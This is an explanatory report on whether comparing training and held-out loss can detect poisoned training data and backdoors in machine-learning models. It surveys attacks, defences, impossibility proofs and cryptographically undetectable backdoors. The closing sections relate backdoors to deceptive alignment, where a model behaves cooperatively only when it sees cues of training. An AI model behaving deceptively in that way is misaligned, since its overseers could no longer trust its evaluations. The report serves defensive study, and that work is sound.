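# Detecting poisoned training data by comparing training and held-out loss

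## Training loss, held-out loss and poisoned data

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. One way to look for it is to compare the model's average error on its training data (training loss) with its average error on data kept out of training (held-out loss), both of which most developers already record. If an attacker plants a pattern that occurs only in the training data, the model can learn it and lower its training loss without getting better at its real task. The gap between the two losses should then widen, but whether it does depends on the attacker's goal and on where the held-out data came from.

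### How training lowers a loss

An image classifier is a function that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each class. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training requires pictures with known labels and a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the goal as finding the parameters that minimize the total loss over the training examples. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so in practice an algorithm takes a small batch of examples, adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next batch.

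The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a single example it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p is 0.9, and 2.303 nats when p is 0.1. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Language models use the same loss, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the right answer.

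Training loss is the average of this score over the training data, and held-out loss is the average over data not used in training. The gap is held-out loss minus training loss at the same point in training.

Loss and accuracy can change separately. McAllester (2020) notes in *Regularization*, a set of course slides, that training generally minimizes cross-entropy while people often care about the error rate. A model that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 are both correct, but their losses are 0.673 and 0.010. Much of the research on poisoning reports only accuracy. Unchanged accuracy suggests that held-out loss has not changed much either, but does not guarantee it.

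Early in training, both losses fall together because the first things a model learns, such as the rough outline of a horse or a truck, also apply to new pictures. Later, training error usually keeps falling while held-out error reaches a low point and then starts to rise, as Ma (2025) describes in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, notes on a standard textbook. Even on clean data, training loss typically ends up below the loss on fresh data, because the algorithm chose the parameters to suit the training sample. Anyone who treats a gap as a sign of poisoning therefore has to argue that it is larger than a clean dataset would have produced.

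A very low training loss is weak evidence of anything, because deep networks can usually fit every training example perfectly, even in datasets of millions, according to *Generalization in Deep Learning* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Part of that fit is memorisation, meaning that the model fits individual examples in a way that does not carry over to new examples from the same source. Average losses also hide what happens to individual examples, since an example's loss trajectory, the sequence of its losses during training, can look quite different from the average curve.

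### Backdoors, triggers and a running example

The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. The form of poisoning most relevant here plants a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern, word or phrase. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in 2017.

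CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Developers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. For example, an attacker might pick 500 training images, paste a white square of 3 by 3 pixels (the trigger) into the lower right corner of each, and change all 500 labels to "airplane". The poisoning rate, α, is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 1%. The attacker hopes the trained model will classify a photograph of a dog as an airplane when the square is in its corner, and as a dog otherwise.

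*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), a paper on removing backdoors, reports measurements for this set-up. The backdoored network classified 93.12% of ordinary test images correctly. Its attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, was 74.20%. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists an accuracy of 93.65% for the same type of network trained on untouched images. The difference is 53 test images in 10,000, and some of it may be chance because the two figures come from separate projects. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% increased the attack success rate to 89.52% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 92.35%.

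The network learns the square because it predicts "airplane" almost without exception in the training set and is much simpler to recognise than an airplane. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in a network for handwritten digits that appeared to recognise only the trigger.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the labels, so the training set might contain pictures of dogs and ships marked "airplane", which a person who looks at them will notice. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps a plausible label. NIST points out that this restriction is often realistic, because an attacker may be able to submit files to a malware database without controlling their labels.

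Pasting the square only on real airplanes is not enough, however, because the model can already recognise those images by their content without relying on the square. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) addresses this by slightly distorting the poisoned images, which makes them harder to classify by content and the model more likely to learn the trigger. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but the attack in *Narcissus* (2022) needs only 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in CIFAR-10, and barely changes accuracy on ordinary images.

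### Two aims of an attacker

Some attackers try to make the model do badly on everything by corrupting enough of the training data or corrupting it cleverly enough. NIST calls this availability poisoning, while Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, call it "indiscriminate". But an attacker who plants a backdoor needs the model to keep doing well on clean data, because a user who sees poor results will discard it.

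In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) ran both kinds of attack on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. To ruin a model, they gave a random share of the training images random wrong labels. To plant a backdoor, they added a 3-by-3 white square to images and relabelled them as class 0. The table shows their MNIST results at a poisoning rate of 20%.

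| Model | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

Flipped labels lowered the accuracy of the two linear models by five to seven points, while the backdoor lowered it by about one point or less and worked nearly every time. The random forest lost less than a point even with a fifth of its labels wrong, so even an attack meant to do visible damage can fail to do so. None of these models is a neural network, but Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can be just as hard to notice in one. They used a single bright pixel as the trigger and trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways one digit can be misread as another. Error on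 clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and they concluded that testing on clean validation images cannot by itself detect the attack.

NIST says that monitoring standard performance metrics usually exposes availability poisoning, because it degrades performance so much. Cinà and colleagues describe targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants one particular input misclassified and leaves the rest alone. This will barely change an average over thousands of held-out examples.

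### What the comparison is supposed to catch

The comparison relies on artefacts, which are patterns that predict the label or next token in the training data but not in the data the model is meant for. If a model can learn an artefact, its training loss should fall, but its held-out loss should not, because the artefact is missing from the held-out data or has no predictive value there.

The argument works best when the artefact runs through the whole training set, as it does in unlearnable examples, which are training data that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that models trained on them do badly on clean data. A model can lower its training loss on such data by learning only the artefact. With the white square on 1% of CIFAR-10, however, the other 49,500 training images have no square, and the model can lower its loss on them only by learning what the ten classes look like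 or by memorising the images. What it learns about the classes also helps on the test images, so held-out loss falls along with training loss, whether or not there is a backdoor.

The comparison also depends on where the held-out data came from. A trusted held-out set is data that someone collected independently of the suspect training data and believes to be clean. A same-source held-out set is a random split of the suspect dataset, so it shares any artefact the dataset contains. Ordinary practice produces a same-source set. Cinà and colleagues describe a user who gathers data from the internet or an outside vendor and then splits it into training and test sets.

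With a same-source held-out set, an artefact lowers both training and held-out loss. A model that has learned "square means airplane" will correctly predict the label of every square in the held-out split, because those squares also carry the attacker's label. Memorising particular training images lowers only the training loss, so a gap between the two losses on a same-source set suggests memorisation. Only a trusted set can show that a model has learned a rule that holds throughout the suspect dataset but fails outside it.

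In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading a held-out set can be when it comes from the same source as the training data. They poisoned one task in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks one after another. In one version of the attack, they applied an image corruption such as blur to half the task's classes, so the model could separate classes partly by whether a picture was corrupted. Accuracy on clean test images from that task dropped by 26.7 percentage points, to 52.2%, but accuracy on a validation split of the poisoned data still looked reasonable. Without the attack, validation and test accuracy were almost the same. They add that a defender facing a new task does not know what accuracy to expect, so a merely decent validation score raises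 no suspicion.

A related failure occurs outside data poisoning. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) examines networks trained to satisfy a physical equation, here one for fluid flow, when an attacker changes a constant in the equation. Setting that constant 10% too low produced a solution with an error of 62.5%, yet the training loss was 0.00324, compared with 0.00334 for the clean run. A loss computed against a corrupted equation or corrupted data measures how well the network fits the corruption, so the training loss could not reveal the error. In another corrupted run, comparison with an independent published benchmark did reveal the damage. These are single runs, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers.

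Trusted data is often hard to get. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists limited access to a trusted clean set among the practical constraints on defenders. Many defences still assume that one is available. Several in *BackdoorBench* start with clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. Independently collected data may also differ from the training data because it comes from another place or time. This distribution shift can open a gap between training and held-out loss even when no one has poisoned the data.

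### A loss alarm from 2017

The proposal to use loss as a warning of poisoning goes back at least to *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017). The paper considers a model that was trained on good data and keeps learning from new inputs, some of which an attacker may supply. Its procedure computes the loss of each incoming example and records a warning whenever the loss exceeds a threshold. Once the number of warnings passes a second threshold, the procedure checks the model's accuracy on a validation set. It raises an alarm if the accuracy is abnormal and otherwise resets the count to zero. Using loss was attractive because retraining already computes it, whereas regular accuracy checks take extra work.

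Yang and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST with a small network that had 96.82% accuracy. Every poisoned input had a clearly larger loss than any normal one. This perfect separation was on an easy dataset and against attacks built to destroy accuracy. The separation would probably be less clear on messier data, because odd or accidentally mislabelled images also have high losses. Such images would raise the false positive rate, the share of clean examples (or clean datasets) that a detector flags as poisoned.

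This alarm flags unusually high loss on single examples before the model has fitted them, whereas comparing training and held-out loss flags an average training loss that is suspiciously low relative to the held-out loss. Both approaches can miss a backdoor. A photograph of a dog with a white square and the label "airplane" would probably trigger a warning when it first arrived, because a clean model would classify it as a dog. But the procedure then checks the model's accuracy, and a backdoored model passes that check, so the procedure would clear its warnings and continue training.

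## Theory: what a gap between two averages can and cannot identify

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a share α of the training examples. Write L_clean for the model's mean loss on the clean training examples, L_poison for its mean loss on the poisoned ones, and L_test for its mean loss on a trusted held-out set. Training loss is then a weighted average:

L_train = (1 − α) L_clean + α L_poison

Subtracting it from L_test gives the gap:

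gap = (L_test − L_clean) + α (L_clean − L_poison)

The ordinary term, L_test − L_clean, would exist even without an attack. It includes the effects of overfitting and any distribution shift between the clean training examples and the held-out ones. The poison term, α (L_clean − L_poison), is the direct contribution of the poisoned examples. It widens the gap if their loss is lower than that of the clean examples. An attack can also change the ordinary term indirectly, by making the model worse on clean images.

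A successful backdoor has little such indirect effect. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) treat a poisoned dataset as the same kind of mixture and prove upper bounds on the resulting model's error on each part. Its expected error on clean data is at most 1/(1 − α) times its error on the mixture, plus a term that shrinks as the trigger moves the poisoned examples further from the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the factor 1/(1 − α) is 1.01.

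Because of the penalty, a more conspicuous trigger can affect the averages less. When Wang and colleagues put a faint square with a pixel value of 15 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 90% accuracy on ordinary images and 87% on images with the trigger. Doubling the pixel value to 30 raised these accuracies to 93% and 99%.

### The white square in numbers

In the running example, 500 of the 50,000 training images carry the white square, so α is 0.01. Suppose the network learns the square early, so that L_poison is close to 0 while L_clean is still 1.0. The poison term is then about 0.01 × (1.0 − 0), or 0.01 nats. By the end of training the network has fitted the clean images too, and L_clean might be 0.02, which would shrink the poison term to about 0.0002 nats even though the backdoor works as well as before.

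These losses are illustrative, but the limit on the poison term is general. Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so that term can never exceed α times L_clean. This limit shrinks as the model fits its clean training data. The same limit applies to language models, with tokens in place of images.

The average loss over a test set is uncertain because a different sample of test images would give a different average. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of their number. If the standard deviation is 1 nat, the standard error for 10,000 images is 0.01 nats, the same size as the poison term at its early peak. A clean dataset would produce an excess that large by chance about one time in six. A defender would need 40,000 test images for an excess of 0.01 nats to equal two standard errors, and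 100 million for an excess of 0.0002 nats.

The main problem is that the defender observes only the total gap, and a larger test set would not solve it. Suppose that late in training L_train is 0.0198 and L_test is 0.30. A backdoor on 1% of the data fits these figures, with L_clean at 0.02 and L_poison at 0. So does a clean dataset on which the network reached a training loss of 0.0198. Any pair of averages can be explained without poisoning by setting α to zero and L_clean to the training loss. To tell the two cases apart in this example, the defender would need to know the expected ordinary term to within 0.0002 nats, when the term itself is 0.28.

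### When the whole training set carries the artefact

At α = 1 there are no clean training examples, so L_clean cancels out of the formula and the gap is L_test − L_poison. If the model has learned only the artefact, L_poison might be 0.01, while on clean images the model does no better than guessing. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats, so the gap is about 2.29. That is more than 200 times the poison term of the white square at its peak, and sampling error no longer matters. A model that is confidently wrong on clean images would have an even larger gap.

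The poison term can also be negative. This happens whenever the poisoned examples have a higher loss than the clean ones, as one would expect early in training if the attacker assigned labels at random. If α = 0.2, L_clean = 0.5 and L_poison = 3.0, the poison term is −0.5 and the training loss is 1.0. If L_test is 0.6, held-out loss is then lower than training loss, the opposite of the wide gap a defender would be looking for.

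A backdoor may also pass through this stage, because a dog labelled "airplane" should have a high loss until the network has learned to associate the square with that label. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe a defence called iterative trimmed loss minimisation that relies on this. It repeatedly selects the training examples with the lowest losses and updates the model only on those, assuming that clean examples have lower losses than poisoned ones. They report that this assumption has held up in practice. But it can fail once a network has learned the trigger, and the procedure would then keep the poisoned examples it was meant to drop. Neither a low nor a high loss reliably indicates poison without some idea of how far training has progressed.

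### Adding a same-source held-out set

A defender who has both kinds of held-out data can split the gap in another way, this time into parts that are measurable. Let L_same be the loss on a same-source held-out set:

L_test − L_train = (L_same − L_train) + (L_test − L_same)

Here L_same − L_train measures memorisation, and L_test − L_same measures mismatch between the suspect dataset and the trusted one.

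This is a standard tool for finding faults in machine-learning systems. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineers, calls the same-source set a "training dev set". His example is a cat detector trained on a mixture of internet pictures and photographs from a mobile app, where only performance on the app matters. He holds back some of the mixture as the training dev set and uses app photographs alone as the "dev set", which corresponds to the trusted set here. The table gives his error rates on the training, training dev and dev sets, except for the row on a small backdoor, which this report adds.

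| Training loss | Same-source held-out loss | Trusted held-out loss | Ng's example | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | 1%, 5%, 5% | Memorisation |
| Low | Low | High | 1%, 1.5%, 10% | An artefact or a distribution shift |
| High | High | High | 10%, 11%, 12% | The model has not learned the training data well |
| High | High | Higher still | 10%, 11%, 20% | Poor learning together with an artefact or a shift |
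| Low | Low | Low | none | No widespread artefact, though a backdoor on a few examples remains possible |

The comparison helps a little even with the white square. If the backdoor works, images with the square in the same-source set have a loss near zero, while the clean images there have the same loss as other unseen images. If that clean loss is 0.30 late in training, L_same is 0.297 and the mismatch is 0.003 nats. The mismatch is 15 times the poison term in the ordinary gap at the same stage, because it scales with the loss on unseen clean images, which does not vanish during training. It is still less than a third of the sampling error for 10,000 images.

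Even when the mismatch is large, the pattern does not distinguish an attack from an accident. Ng's cat detector had a mismatch without any attack, because internet pictures are sharper and framed differently from phone snapshots. Ng also warns about a developer who simulates people talking in cars by laying the same hour of car noise over 1,000 hours of speech. A person would hardly notice the repetition, but a model may overfit to that hour. A random split puts the same noise in both the training and held-out data, so one would expect a low same-source loss and a high loss on recordings from other cars, as if someone had planted the noise on purpose.

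For a mismatch, Ng advises going through about 100 of the misclassified examples by hand to work out how they differ from the training data. That can identify the artefact, but finding out who put it there and why requires looking into the dataset's history.

### Detection without knowing the attack

The averages discard a lot of information, so a statistic that keeps more of it might do better. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, show that this approach also has a limit. In their set-up, an attacker may replace a share of the training data with examples from a different distribution before standard training. A detector must then decide whether the attacker did so, and one that guesses is wrong half the time.

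They consider several detectors with different information. The weakest has the trained model and some extra clean samples. A stronger one has the training set, and the strongest knows the clean distribution exactly. If the number of possible examples is infinite, even the strongest detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. This result also applies to comparing training loss with trusted held-out loss, because that comparison uses only a trained model, its training data and a clean sample.

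For example, an attacker could draw examples from a secret subset of all the clean images that is tiny compared with the full set but vast compared with the training set. No image would then appear twice, and nothing would look out of place. Only an enormous dataset would contain enough repeats to reveal the poisoning. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. By the formula of Pichler and colleagues, a detector that is wrong 10% of the time would need a training set whose size is a number more than 3,600 digits long, unless the clean and poisoned distributions hardly overlap.

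This result covers the worst case over all possible attacks, whereas most real attackers paste a square onto the image. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in particular settings, and they prove that a detector can succeed if it is also given the attacker's distribution. They conclude that every detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designer states it. They also observe that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate reported for clean ones.

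### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about how the data is distributed, nobody can tell a trigger from a feature that belongs in the dataset. In one demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they pasted computer-rendered hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so it is hard to say why a detector should reject it.

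The other demonstration left the training data untouched. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made a classifier label it "tennis ball". The ball acts as a trigger and fits most definitions of one, but it was in the training set because ImageNet has a class for tennis balls. The paper also cites earlier work in which deer antlers had the same effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Every defence therefore rests on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues review the common ones. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, which an attacker who knows about the defence can prevent. Others assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is, for example, a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned examples does not help the model on clean ones, which can fail for clean-label attacks because the poisoned examples are correctly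 labelled.

Their own assumption concerns how strongly a feature affects the model. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "has cat ears" or "has a red square in it". Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k examples that have it, not counting the one under test. Their output measure is the classification margin, which is higher the more clearly the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature at k is

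s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much one more training example with that feature improves the model on other examples with it. For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, but one more picture with grass in it changes very little.

To measure this, they put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10 images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Each half contained on average 250 of the 500 images with squares, but the number varied by chance, so they could plot the models' output on each image against that number. The output rose steadily with the number of squares in training for images that had a square, and did not change for clean images.

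The flat result for clean images supports the account of the averages given above. Within the sampled range, more poison had no visible effect on the models' outputs for clean images they had not trained on, so there is little reason to expect a change in held-out loss. The signal appeared only in the outputs for the poisoned images.

Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the trigger is the strongest feature among those that occur in the same number of examples. They argue that a successful attack takes the model from doing badly on the trigger with no poisoned examples to doing well with all of them, so the trigger's strength must be large at some number of poisoned examples in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's.

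The weak point is the assumption of "somewhere in between", which they tested on eight attacks by checking how well the measured strength separated poisoned from clean images. Their score is the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The score was between 97.0% and 99.9% for seven attacks, but 60.9% for the eighth, a dirty-label attack on 5% of the images. Half of that dataset already contained so many triggers that the model had learned all it could from them, and one more made no difference. The score rose to 99.34% when they trained on random subsets of 30% instead, but a defender would not know in advance that smaller subsets were needed.

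Those scores use knowledge of which images are poisoned. To score images without that knowledge, Khaddaj and colleagues fit a linear formula that predicts the output on each image from which other images were in the training set, then search for a group of images that raise one another's outputs the most. The resulting scores separated poisoned from clean images less well, at between 74.4% and 95.5%. In their first test, with 1.5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored network classified only 19.90% of images carrying the trigger correctly. After they removed the 10% of training images with the highest scores and retrained, it classified 85.06% correctly. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.64% to 85.05%.

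This works well as a repair but is weak evidence of an attack. If 1.5% of the data is poisoned and the procedure removes a tenth of it, at least 85% of the removed images are clean. The search also ranks features by strength, whether or not anyone planted them, so on a clean dataset the procedure would remove the examples of the strongest natural feature.

Cases like the tennis balls and antlers occur in many models. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, all trained in the ordinary way on clean data. They counted a natural backdoor wherever one fixed change to the input made the model misclassify most examples while a person would still see the original class. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

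A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, made a standard ImageNet classifier give the same wrong answer for 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. The deliberately planted patch used for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets, and partly to model design and training methods. Existing scanners, built for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315. A scanner can therefore miss most weaknesses of this kind, and finding a working trigger does not by itself prove that anyone tampered with the data.

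### Spare capacity in the model

Whether a model can learn a backdoor and still perform well on clean data depends on the model as well as the data. Manoj and Blum study this for two-class problems where some model in the available family labels everything correctly. The attacker takes examples of one class, applies a patch that does not change their true class, gives them the other label and adds them to the training set. The learner picks a model with the fewest errors on the combined data.

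"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" defines memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a family of models can label in any way while still agreeing with the true labels on real data. Inputs are irrelevant if they essentially never occur in the real data. This is narrower than memorising training images, because it counts only the capacity left over after a model has fitted the real data.

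Suppose each input has two coordinates, the second coordinate is zero for every real input, and the model is a weighted sum of the two. The second weight has no effect on real inputs, so the learner can set it to anything. An attacker can therefore choose that weight by giving some training examples a non-zero second coordinate and the wrong label. In general, if the real data occupies only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. The capacity is zero if real data can appear anywhere in a solid convex region and the model is a flat boundary through the origin, because any movement of the boundary would misclassify some real data.

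Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack of this kind can succeed if the capacity for patched inputs is at least one, but not if it is zero. Photographs probably resemble the first case, since they make up a small fraction of all possible pixel arrays. Wang and colleagues take a different approach and reach the compatible result that a trigger works, however faint it is, if it lies along a direction in which clean data does not vary at all.

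By the theorem, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the model family and how reliable the backdoor must be, but not on the amount of clean data. As the clean dataset grows, the attacker can keep adding the same number, so α shrinks towards zero, and so does the poison term in the gap, which is proportional to α. Therefore, no fixed threshold on the gap can catch every successful attack, even with a test set large enough to eliminate sampling error.

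Adversarial training can reveal poisoning that the ordinary training loss does not show. It minimises the loss under the worst patch that an attacker could apply to each example. Ordinary training can fit both a clean dog image labelled "dog" and a dog image that has a square added and is labelled "airplane". Adversarial training cannot easily fit both, because the model must classify the clean image as "dog" under every allowed patch, including the square. If the training set contains enough poisoned examples, this worst-case loss stays high, which gives the defender a reason to inspect the data.

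Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough data, a learner of this kind will with high probability either produce a model that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. In their MNIST experiments, the worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and models with a low worst-case training loss also had a low worst-case loss on test data. The warning sign here is therefore a high training loss, whereas someone comparing ordinary averages would look for a low one.

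However, the learner has to know which patches the attacker might use and be able to find the model with the lowest worst-case loss, which may be computationally infeasible. Manoj and Blum leave open to what extent adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning, and a trial on handwritten digits does not settle the question.

Finally, Manoj and Blum prove that two ways of responding to an alarm are nearly equivalent. A defender can filter the training set, removing enough poisoned examples that adversarial training on the rest gives a good model, or use a learning method that tolerates the poison and produces a resistant model directly. A filtering method yields a robust learning method if at most a third of the data is poisoned. Conversely, a learning method that tolerates twice the actual share of poison yields a filter if that share is at most a sixth. The equivalence concerns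 how much data each task needs, and it extends to computing time only where the model with the lowest worst-case loss can be found efficiently. Where the equivalence applies, a defender cannot get a resistant model without the work of identifying poisoned examples, and comparing two average losses does not identify any.

### An attacker who controls training

The results of Wang, Pichler, Khaddaj, Manoj and their co-authors all concern data poisoning, where the attacker alters the dataset and someone else trains the model. To find a natural backdoor, the attacker doesn't even need to alter the dataset and only has to search a finished model. An attacker who trains the model, or who can edit it afterwards, is much harder to catch.

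*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model will pass if the bank tests it on held-out applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and behaves normally if it does not. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who lacks the key and can only query the original and altered models cannot find an input on which they differ in any feasible amount of time. The backdoored model therefore does as well as the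 original on held-out data.

Loss curves are even less useful for detecting a second construction, in which the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the bank's own, unaltered data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. There is no poisoned data, so α and the poison term are both zero. Under similar assumptions, the bank could not detect the tampering even by inspecting the data and every parameter of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and leave other training algorithms as an open question. They also remark that backdoors planted through data poisoning probably would not be undetectable in this strong sense, because some defences look for statistical traces of the poisoned examples.

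If nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may still be possible to tell when someone is using it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game in which the attacker can change the model in any way:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
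3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

A held-out set is almost useless here because, if ε is one in a million, a test set of 10,000 inputs will contain on average at most 0.01 inputs on which the two functions disagree. The defender's advantage comes from the particular input in step 4.

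The defender can win the game only if the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could pick two functions that differ on one input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost always if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the family of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, and it governs how many examples one needs to learn a function from the family. To win, the defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, trains a new model on them, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the new models give a different label from the suspect function on the input being tested, the defender declares that input a trigger.

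This works because a sample of up to 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of containing any input on which the backdoored function differs from the original. Most of the new models therefore learn from uncorrupted labels. But the sample must also be large enough to learn from, and that minimum size depends on the VC dimension. When ε is too large, no sample size meets both conditions.

Christiano and colleagues consider defences under realistic limits on computing time. They prove that any family of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently, but the reverse does not hold. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defender needs no learning and can just check how deep in the tree the input ends up, since a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long branch. For general circuits, which are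 about as expressive as neural networks, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that an efficient defender cannot detect the altered answer.

The motivation for studying the game is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when there are cues that it is in training and uncooperatively when those cues are missing. The original function corresponds to the cooperative model, the backdoored function to the deceptive model, and the trigger to an input that lacks the cues. Held-out data from the training distribution would very rarely contain such inputs, so the deceptive model's average loss on that data would look normal.

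They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, whereas the inputs that set off a deceptive model's bad behaviour would depend on what the model had learned about its own situation. The voting defence may succeed only because of that difference, and it requires training new models by a process similar to the one assumed to have produced the deception. Alignment Research Center's own plainer account of the work, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, argues that it is still reasonable to suppose ε is small enough for a defence to be possible in principle. If a deceptive model departed from the cooperative one on more than a very small share of inputs, the departures would show up often during training, and training would remove them.

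The impossibility proof for circuits also depends on the attacker's key being secret, because a defender who had it could easily spot the trigger. For an ordinary training run, the nearest equivalent to the key is a record of the run. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the paper, Hilton suggests examining the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor enters.

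## Experiments in which the whole training set carries an artefact

Most of the evidence on artefacts across a whole training set comes from research on unlearnable examples, where the person altering the data is usually trying to protect it. For example, someone might add faint noise to photographs before posting them so that a company that scrapes them cannot train a useful face recogniser. For the company, this is availability poisoning.

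### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced noise that makes each training image as easy as possible to classify. Let x_i be an image, y_i its label, δ_i the noise added to it and f_θ a network with parameters θ. The noise comes from solving

min over θ of the average over i of [ min over δ_i of loss(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i) ]

where no pixel value may change by more than 8 out of 255, too little for a person to notice. This is a min-min problem, because the parameters and the noise both serve to lower the same loss. In adversarial training, by contrast, the noise raises the loss that the parameters lower. Huang and colleagues solve the problem by alternating between the two:

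1. Train a source network for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Keep the network fixed and adjust the noise in small steps that lower the loss, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat until the network's error rate on the noisy images falls below a set threshold.

A network learns from the remaining error, so an image whose loss is already near zero hardly changes the parameters. The noise is either sample-wise, with a separate pattern for each image, or class-wise, with one pattern per class added to every image in that class.

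Huang and colleagues then trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on clean ones. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.77% to 19.93% with sample-wise noise and from 94.95% to 16.42% with class-wise noise. Random guessing would give 10%. Three other types of network trained on the altered images scored between 13% and 29%.

These accuracies set a minimum for the loss. When a network misclassifies an image, it has given the right class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A network that misclassifies 80.07% of test images therefore has a held-out loss of at least 0.55 nats, and much more if it gives the wrong classes high probability. Its training loss, however, should be close to zero. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) found that training accuracy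 on such data quickly reached 100%.

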